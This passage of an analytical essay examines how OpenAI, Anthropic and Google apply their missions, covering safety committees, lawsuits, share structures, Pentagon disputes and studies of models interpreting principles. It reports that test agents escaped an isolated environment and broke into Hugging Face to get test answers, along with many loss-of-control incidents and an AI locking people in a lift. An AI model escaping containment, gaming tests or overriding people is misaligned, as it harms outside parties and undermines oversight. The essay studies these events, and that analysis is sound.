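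Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained similar terms. The Delaware Department of Justice explained that under state law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". She is elected by the voters of a state with about a million people. She can hold OpenAI to these terms, but she has no better way than its directors to find out what the other eight billion people want.

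### Two formal delays

The most direct evidence that this system has affected a release comes from the trial in *Musk v. Altman*. In May 2026 Kolter testified that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, usually a critic of OpenAI, called this encouraging.

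The committee is hard to dismiss as a formality after Kolter's testimony, which shows that a model can reach a late stage at OpenAI and still be delayed because directors of the nonprofit asked for more. The safety team in the dispute over testing would want this kind of delay.

But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why. The committee existed before the 2025 agreements, so one or both requests may have come before the mission-only duty took effect. A three-month delay over a danger that the company was willing to accept would be much stronger evidence that the mission decided a dispute than a two-day delay to finish tests. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respected the committee or that the delays caused them little trouble.

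It is also unclear what part the mission played. A hospital's safety committee can postpone opening an operating theatre because the inspection is incomplete, without needing a theory of human welfare, and the SSC may have reasoned in the same way. Nobody has publicly described a case in which the safety rules were satisfied and the company wanted to proceed, but the SSC refused because humanity would lose more than it gained. Such a case would be better evidence that the mission had decided something.

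### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's oversight faced a more serious test in July 2026, when the company was measuring the hacking skills of experimental models in a supposedly isolated computing environment. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to obtain the answers to their test and had accessed five customer datasets.

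OpenAI's staff had missed several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, people investigating suspicious activity traced it to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

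Employees made decisions about safety and security at each of these points, but the mission-only duty binds directors. If no director heard about the warnings, the duty could not have affected what happened. The SSC's remit covers developing models as well as releasing them, so the tests fell within it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. OpenAI has announced that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident.

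The mission would not obviously have helped the employees who let the tests continue. OpenAI needs to know how well a model can hack before it can judge whether to release it, so stopping the tests would also have had a downside for safety. The employees lacked a correct estimate of how far the agents could get, and perhaps a rule that any escape stops the tests until someone senior approves a restart.

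The incident also complicates the case for delay. In the invented release decision, holding a model back carried no risk, but at OpenAI the damage came from unreleased models. A safety team that wins three more months of testing makes the public safer only if the tests themselves are secure. Halting releases does not address this danger, so the SSC would have to use its broader authority over how OpenAI develops its models.

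Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident the most serious, partly because the agents worked together on a large scale. The comparison suggests that OpenAI's unusual structure did not cause the failure, but it gives no sign that the structure made OpenAI more careful than its rivals.

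### Astra's path to release

OpenAI prepared its next major model, Astra, while it was still dealing with the incident. The dates come mainly from Not For Private Gain's account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may have critical hacking abilities and that some training and testing is on hold |
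| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI publishes its plans for Astra and promises a release "soon" |
| 9 September | Christiano joins the nonprofit's board |
| By 14 September | OpenAI has released Astra models |

Under OpenAI's procedures, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can then demand more safeguards. If the question reaches the company's board, the directors must decide it based only on the mission.

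Before releasing Astra, OpenAI kept a significant number of training and testing jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. It said it did this because the model might have reached the critical level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. So a specific finding about hacking ability triggered the one pause that OpenAI explained in public. The mission may have been why OpenAI had such a policy, but Anthropic and Google have adopted comparable policies under different missions.

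The later steps are harder to follow. Not For Private Gain's account does not mention any decision by the SSC about Astra. The committee may have examined the model closely and approved it, or relied on the company's own assessment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The SSC had the authority to make publication a condition of release, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee considered doing so.

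One reported feature of Astra would have been a good test of the mission-only duty. Not For Private Gain cites a press report that the model uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the report is right, the duty would forbid directors to accept the loss of monitoring for the sake of profit, but would let them accept it so that a cheaper model could reach more people. An outsider who knew only that they had accepted it could not tell which reason they had. Minutes written at the time would help, and Not For Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to require the SSC to document its decisions as it makes them.

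### Staff, scope and the missing report

Critics doubt that the SSC can supervise OpenAI with the resources it has. Its members are part-time directors, and the company has thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly for its grants programmes, and still had no chief executive. The 2025 agreement entitles the nonprofit to use the company's staff and technology for free when it reasonably needs them, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The agreement therefore would not explain any shortage of staff at the SSC. The directors may not have asked for help, or they may have asked without telling the public.

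OpenAI does not appear to have answered the complaint about staffing directly. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, came closest when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he said research and safety were both the company's job and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This division of labour is reasonable for research, since a second set of laboratories would be wasteful, but it leaves out the nonprofit's duty to check the company's work. When the news organisation CalMatters asked in 2025 how OpenAI would protect the nonprofit's independence, the company did not respond, according to LAist.

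The critics' other main complaint is that nobody outside OpenAI knows which decisions the SSC can review. Not For Private Gain has asked, for example, whether the SSC reviewed the contract OpenAI reached with the US Department of Defense in February 2026, hours after President Trump ordered an end to the government's contracts with Anthropic. If selling models to the military is a safety and security issue, directors had to ignore the revenue and consider only whether the deal would help AGI benefit humanity; otherwise, they could weigh the revenue too. The mission does not settle whether the deal was right, because a supporter could argue that stronger democracies benefit humanity, and an opponent that more capable weapons endanger it.

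OpenAI could answer many of these questions in its first annual report on the mission. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in the report, including how often the SSC had delayed a release and when managers had told it about safety incidents. It also asked whether OpenAI still stands by its Charter's promise to help a careful rival. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the report seemed due by late October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. The agreement requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first, so OpenAI could argue that it is not late.

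A one-page report could list how many releases the SSC reviewed, how many it delayed and how long each delay lasted, without revealing how a model works or where its defences are weak. The public would learn more from that page than it did from Kolter's testimony, but still would not know whether the committee had chosen well. The agreement requires the company to "demonstrate" progress towards the mission but sets no measure of progress, so OpenAI could meet the requirement with figures on how many people use ChatGPT.

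Other groups have asked Bonta to reopen the agreement. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition that includes Economic Security California wanted him to assess whether the nonprofit's board is independent enough to oversee its assets and whether it has kept its commitments.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. On 16 November he sued the nonprofit and the company, accusing them of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

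The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* pleads unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI breached its mission. The opening paragraphs mention neither the mission nor the 2025 agreement, though both may matter to the detailed allegations, for instance as public promises that OpenAI failed to keep. Some of the allegations could also have appeared in a lawsuit about the mission. The complaint blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If the company's directors had those priorities, that would be hard to reconcile with their duty to consider only the mission on safety issues.

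California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In much of his case under it, Bonta compares what OpenAI told the public with what it did, and a judge can make that comparison without deciding what benefits humanity. For example, he alleges that OpenAI promised constant oversight of its experiments but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua, OpenAI also acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27.

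In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A public nuisance interferes with a right that a community shares, for example by polluting a river or blocking a road. California's courts require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, and they decide whether it is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct. That resembles the weighing that "benefit all of humanity" demands, but judges have long experience of nuisance cases, and this one concerns an attack that has already happened to an identifiable victim. They would have far less experience and evidence to draw on if asked whether humanity would gain more from a release in March or June.

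The choice of law also avoids the deference that courts give a charity's directors, who could have answered that they honestly believed the tests served the mission. Good faith is a much weaker defense against a claim that the company misled its customers or endangered strangers.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants the company to give up any profits from those practices and pay a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted each person who received a misleading statement. The orders probably matter more than the penalties, because a judge who granted them would have to specify what OpenAI must do, such as how it isolates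 its tests or who must monitor them.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The complaint disputes that cooperation, alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Pusateri's argument about other laboratories might help OpenAI if the court asks what a reasonable developer would have done. It would be weaker against a claim based on the mission, because OpenAI promised to put humanity's interests ahead of investors' on safety whatever its competitors did.

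Bonta may still think the mission is enforceable. He may have wanted a legal theory that he could also use against developers with no charitable purpose. A claim under the 2025 agreement might also have drawn attention to the weaknesses of a deal he negotiated himself. And OpenAI had met several of the conditions that are easiest to check, such as appointing a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. The earlier *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* urged him to use his powers over charities to move OpenAI's charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. That remedy would have changed who controls the assets without making the tests any safer.

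Still, when an attorney general with authority over the nonprofit sued to change how OpenAI tests its models, he did not base his claims on OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity. He can do so later. He reserved all his rights when he signed the 2025 agreement, which sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, where he filed this case. If the evidence shows that directors knew about the escapes and let the tests continue for commercial reasons, he would have a much stronger claim under the mission-only duty than anyone has had so far.

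## How have Anthropic and Google used their missions in hard decisions?

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent for an attorney general to supervise. It relies mainly on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its directors. Google has neither a nonprofit parent nor a trust. Both companies have had to decide what military work their AI may do, and Anthropic has also had to decide whether to delay its next model.

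### Who controls Anthropic after its share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. The company now has five classes of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Classes T and F have one share each, and together they determine who sits on the board.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides |
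|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the other three directors |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

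In its registration statement, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Danone's investors could campaign to remove a chief executive whose results disappointed them, but at Anthropic such a campaign would need the support of the founders or the trustees.

Anthropic uses the mission to justify this arrangement. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes the filing's description of the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The co-founders also have a great deal of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them. At the offering price of $83, reported by the Associated Press, each co-founder's remaining 20% would be worth about $4 billion.

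The trustees have no such stake. Neil Shah, who chairs the Trust, runs a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees will fill the empty fifth seat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members would probably need help to judge whether strange behaviour in a test was dangerous.

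The Trust's majority, four seats out of seven, is also less secure than it looks. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, one of the four is a "designated" seat. The board's nominating committee, which includes Anthropic's president and co-founder Daniela Amodei, can reject the trustees' choice for that seat and let employees vote on the matter. It can do the same if the trustees try to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The trustees can therefore freely choose and remove only three directors, the same number that the founders elect, and employees may decide who gets the seventh seat.

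OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in November 2023, but they forced the board to take Altman back. Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote, though on a much narrower question. Staff might use it to defend the mission, but those who own shares would have the same mixed motives as OpenAI's employees.

### What the trustees can and cannot stop

When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company indirectly, by choosing directors and giving advice. A few days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal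 article, described the Trust as able to block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. If such a veto exists, it is unclear whether it could cover the release of a model.

Suppose Anthropic's safety team asked for three more months of testing and its executives refused. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, both directors chosen by the Trust. They are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had not seen any explicit requirement to refer such decisions to the board. The trustees could replace directors who let a dangerous release go ahead, but by then the model would probably be in use. OpenAI's Safety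 and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

The Trust may become more important over time. The founders' special share disappears after fewer than three of them have been left in their joint company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission obtains the Trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit. But as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic only has to balance that benefit against other interests, and experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said it has wide leeway to decide how to measure it. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

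### The refusal to drop two limits on Claude

Anthropic had faced a costly decision before the offering. It supplied Claude to the US Department of Defense, which in early 2026 wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department refused. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not give way, and the next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security.

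Amodei justified the refusal by arguing that domestic mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision. He did not base it on "the long-term benefit of humanity". His objection to autonomous weapons could lapse as models improve, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

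Anthropic could have used its mission to defend the opposite choice. It could have argued that stronger democracies make humanity safer, that elected governments should decide how their armies use AI, and that a careful supplier does more good inside the Pentagon than outside it. Amodei himself believes authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. OpenAI, which has a very similar mission, made its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the contract also protected against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two companies may therefore have disagreed less about the limits than about what was needed to secure them.

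The mission alone did not rule out the contract the Pentagon wanted, but the two exceptions did. People can still disagree about how the exceptions apply, such as how many people a system must watch before surveillance counts as "mass". But if Anthropic signed a contract allowing every lawful use, an outsider could read it and see that the company had given up the exceptions, without having to judge whether the contract was good for humanity.

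*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the two main court rulings in the dispute. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

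These cases were about the government's powers and Anthropic's rights, so the judges did not have to decide whether the refusal served humanity. The appeals ruling still matters for any developer that wants to limit how customers use its models. Enforcing a limit requires some continuing influence over the model, and a government can now cite that influence as a reason not to buy from the developer.

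### A delay of at least six weeks

The second decision was to delay pretraining Anthropic's next model from November to January, which Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wrote that Anthropic now required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. Alignment here means that a model reliably behaves as its developers intend, and the security work was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft. No incident had prompted the delay.

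Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But Anthropic ruled out starting training in November because it judged that it had not yet met its new standard, not by appealing to the mission. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay, which doesn't define the standard. If Anthropic starts training in January, an outsider who has only that passage won't be able to tell whether the company met its standard or simply decided that it had waited long enough.

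Anthropic could also have defended starting the training run immediately with the product team's usual argument about less careful rivals. In its registration statement five weeks earlier, the company had taken the position, as Mowshowitz reads it, that any slowdown had to be industry-wide. Delaying one training run does not strictly contradict that position, because it is a much smaller step than slowing the whole field. But the mission had not changed, and it was compatible with both policies.

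The delay may also matter less than it appears. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress. In its model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Every two or three weeks that Anthropic postpones pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by roughly one day, because its other research continues.

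Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. By this estimate, a short wait for every model would have a larger effect than a longer delay to one training run.

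The forecast is a good reason to doubt that the delay gives governments more time to prepare. It matters less to the delay's main purpose, because six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the weights even if the next model arrives almost on schedule. The forecast also weakens the usual objection to waiting. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic would lose little of its lead if its own progress slows by only a few days.

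Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This is closer to what the safety team wanted in the dispute over testing. The condition is more definite than the mission, but Anthropic still decides how much improvement is enough.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic gave something up in both decisions, but its critics ask why it builds such powerful models at all. Anthropic answers that other developers would build them anyway, so humanity is better off if a careful one is among the leaders. Amodei adds that a careful leader can improve its rivals' behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy its published safety methods, and they must match its practices to compete for staff and customers. The argument has four premises, and each needs evidence.

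| Premise | Evidence it needs | What there is so far |
|---|---|---|
| Others would build similar AI almost as soon | How fast the field would move without this developer | Rivals are only months behind, but the developer's own work may have pushed them to go faster |
| The developer is more careful than the others | Outside comparisons of testing, security and incidents | Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, but its models also gained access to other organisations' systems during tests |
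| Being among the leaders makes rivals more careful | Practices that rivals adopted because of this developer | Amodei's account of how rivals respond when they lose recruits |
| These benefits outweigh the harm of a faster race | Estimates of both effects | Amodei's own judgment of Anthropic's record |

Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down that it was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Even if he is right, this informal evidence doesn't show how often they adopt it or whether it makes their models safer.

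The fourth premise is the hardest to support. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10% if Anthropic did not exist. Its careful methods and good example lower the chance by three percentage points, but its presence makes everyone hurry, which raises the chance by two. The chance falls to 9%, so Anthropic has made the world safer. If hurrying adds four points instead, the chance rises to 11%, and the world would be safer without Anthropic. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which case is closer to the truth.

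Amodei acknowledges a "real tension" in leading the field, which gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up AI development. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. This makes the argument a more believable reason to be near the frontier but a weaker reason to lead. A developer that deliberately stayed a few months behind might keep much of its influence while speeding up development less.

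People who want the same outcome can reject the premises. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because of the benefits people would miss. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, more than he argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

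Even if all four premises are true, the argument can justify almost any release. A new model nearly always brings in money, attracts researchers and keeps its developer influential, and there is nearly always a less careful rival. To justify a particular release, the company would have to show that the influence it would lose by waiting three months outweighs the danger of releasing the model now, which doesn't follow from the claim that a careful company should exist.

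Any developer can also make the argument about itself, as OpenAI's lawyers did in 2025 when they defended its need for more capital. But at most one company can be the most careful, so some of those who make the argument must be wrong about the facts.

Amodei's defenders can reply that he does not use the argument to justify hurrying. He writes that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The November delay is some evidence that he means this. But commercial pressure pushes the other way. Mowshowitz takes the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to improve their successors. A month later, Amodei called it dangerous and ill-advised to take this to the extreme of letting models build their successors without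 human intervention or understanding. Anthropic would have to decide how far it could go, and the argument for staying at the frontier would always favour going a little further.

### Google's list of excluded uses

Google has tried to decide in advance which uses of AI it would refuse. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published *AI at Google: Our Principles*, which combined broad aims, such as being "socially beneficial", with a list of applications Google would not pursue.

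The list excluded weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. It also excluded surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms" and technologies whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The entry on technologies likely to cause overall harm was much looser, allowing Google to go ahead despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

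In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been decisive. Still, Google, an ordinary corporation, publicly gave them as a reason for turning down a large customer.

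In February 2025, Google removed the whole list, including the pledges on weapons and surveillance. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and says it will proceed where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing democratic values should help support national security. Amodei makes a similar argument about authoritarian states, but it did not lead Anthropic to drop its limits.

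Google could present both the pledges and their removal as ways to benefit humanity, so DeepMind's mission would not have settled whether to keep them. Nobody outside the company could challenge the change in court on behalf of the public, because Google was free to rewrite its published principles. The same was true of "Don't be evil", the motto that Google featured in its 2004 prospectus. But anyone could compare the old list of principles with the new one and see which promises were missing. They could not do that if a company changed only how it interpreted "benefit humanity".

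### Did the companies' structures make a difference?

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 to see whether their different legal forms affected what they did. She found that all three "move to the beat of the market" and put money first whenever it conflicts with the mission. She attributes this to the cost of training and running AI, which forces them to keep raising money. *Coming Soon* (2026), the announcement of her findings, makes the more cautious claim that structure alone does not force companies to keep to their missions.

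Her stronger claim does not fit Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits. The company gave up government business and accepted a designation that could frighten other customers. The refusal may have been good for business in the long run, because it appealed to researchers and to customers who distrust military AI. But if every sacrifice counts as a clever investment, no decision could show that a company had put its mission first, and her claim cannot be tested. The November delay, which came after she published, is weaker evidence against her because Anthropic may have given up so little by delaying.

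Her account of financial pressure also needs some qualification. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, so it was not about to run out of money. But he estimates that it had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Commitments of that size give a company a strong reason to keep releasing models, even if no investor can vote against its directors.

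Google's record supports Lévesque's more cautious claim better than a comparison of the three companies does. The companies differ in their leaders, customers and age as well as their legal form, so it is hard to know why they acted differently. Google had the same basic structure when it turned down military work in 2018 and when it dropped its pledges in 2025. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a majority of the votes in Alphabet throughout. Something else must explain the change, such as stronger competition, a different political climate or less influence for employees. Anthropic's founders now have similar voting power, which protects the mission only as long as they want it to.

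Google has no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust, but there is no public sign that the trustees used their votes, or threatened to, over either of Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic's executives might have made the same choices without it. Anthropic's legal form made the choices safer for its directors, who could cite the public benefit if shareholders sued. But Google's directors could probably have defended their 2018 refusals as good for the company's reputation. A clearer test of the Trust would come if Anthropic's executives wanted to drop the two limits on Claude for a large contract. The trustees could then replace some of the directors who agreed. At Google in 2025, only the shareholders and the board could do that.

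## Do different readers reach the same answer from a broad principle?

OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to the Pentagon under very similar missions, but they differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much the wording mattered. An experiment can isolate the effect of the wording by giving many readers the same principle and the same cases. Most of the recent experiments use AI models as the readers, because developers already train models on written principles and a model can judge thousands of cases quickly.

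### One sentence as a constitution

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested whether a model could learn to behave well from little more than the instruction to "do what's best for humanity". The researchers wrote nine versions of the idea, such as a question about which answer poses less of a threat to humanity. An AI model compared two possible answers to each of 97,706 questions, using one of the nine versions chosen at random. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which scores answers, and used its scores to train a chatbot.

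For comparison, the team built another preference model from detailed principles about five problem traits: risk-seeking and an AI's stated desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and an identity of its own. Both preference models scored risky and harmless answers to about 1,000 questions on each of nine related traits. The broad principle worked nearly as well as the detailed ones on some traits. It worked badly on the desire for an identity, where its model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The broad principle worked well on these traits only in the largest model tested, with 175 billion parameters.

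The results on ordinary harmfulness were better. On 500 pairs of answers, the largest model trained on the broad principle picked the less harmful answer more accurately than one trained on people's judgments of helpfulness and harm. When its training also rewarded helpfulness, the finished chatbot was almost as harmless as one trained on principles about specific harms, but without that reward it became evasive.

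But the 500 pairs included only those where four people had agreed which answer was less harmful, so the test left out disputed cases, which are the ones a board has to decide. On contested questions, the chatbot mostly declined to take a side. When the team asked whether it would say that "we should welcome immigrants into our country", it replied that people should decide such matters. If a board declines to take a side on a release, it in effect chooses to hold the model back.

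Kundu and colleagues saw a "potentially huge problem" in leaving AI systems to interpret what is good for humanity, because their interpretation would depend on culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that such a bias is hard to detect before a developer deploys the model.

### Cases where principles conflict

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disputed cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will save 50% on IT costs.

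Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. In more than 220,000 of roughly 300,000 cases, at least two models differed significantly in which value they favoured. In more than 70,000 cases, most of the models diverged. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these rates do not describe everyday use. The models had also learned from different companies' rules, so their differences do not show that any one text is unclear.

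A comparison of five OpenAI models is more informative, because all five are supposed to follow the same rules, OpenAI's Model Spec. Three AI judges checked their answers against the full document. They found that all five models complied in 76% of a random sample of cases, but in only 18% of a sample on which the models strongly disagreed. All five failed in 5% of the second sample and 1% of the first. When five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules themselves may be the problem. For example, under the Model Spec, models are supposed to assume good intentions but also withhold dangerous information, so a request that could come from a researcher or a criminal may have no answer that satisfies both rules.

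The judges often disagreed too. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of 5,000 answers as problematic, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Pairs of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of the answers, but they would have agreed on about 52% if they had flagged answers at random at the same rates. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from an experiment by Clifford and colleagues, in which readers applying the same list of principles agreed 73% of the time.

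Most of the judges' disagreements were about interpretation. In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum that avoided evolution and climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. Two judges evaluated it against the same passage about factual accuracy. The o3 judge accepted it because everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate.

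Readers who disagree about whether conduct meets a standard may still agree about which conduct is better. In *BMMS* (2026), three judge models found that GPT-4o had broken its own rules in 9, 14 and 17 of 40 tests, but they ranked the tested models in almost the same order. Similarly, two outsiders might agree that a staged release serves humanity better than a careless one, but disagree about whether either is good enough.

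The Model Spec is far longer than any company's mission. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer test of a mission, because it applied 56 rules from an early version of Claude's constitution one at a time. Five AI judges decided whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. One of the two most disputed rules required an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and at least one judge dissented on it in more than 85% of the conversations.

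That figure probably overstates how often readers would disagree about a real threat to humanity. A single dissenting judge was enough to count as disagreement, and many of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with humanity. A soup recipe doesn't indicate a desire for anyone's benefit, so the judges may have disagreed mainly about whether such an answer breaks the rule. But a board has to settle this kind of question too, for instance when it decides whether the mission bears on a subscription price.

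Even a single reader can reach different answers from the same principle. In a dialogue described by He and colleagues, GPT-4 ran an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's law that a robot must not injure people or let them come to harm. A couple wanted to go down to the lobby during an outbreak of a deadly virus, and GPT-4 locked them in to protect them. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good.

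### Reducing the disagreement

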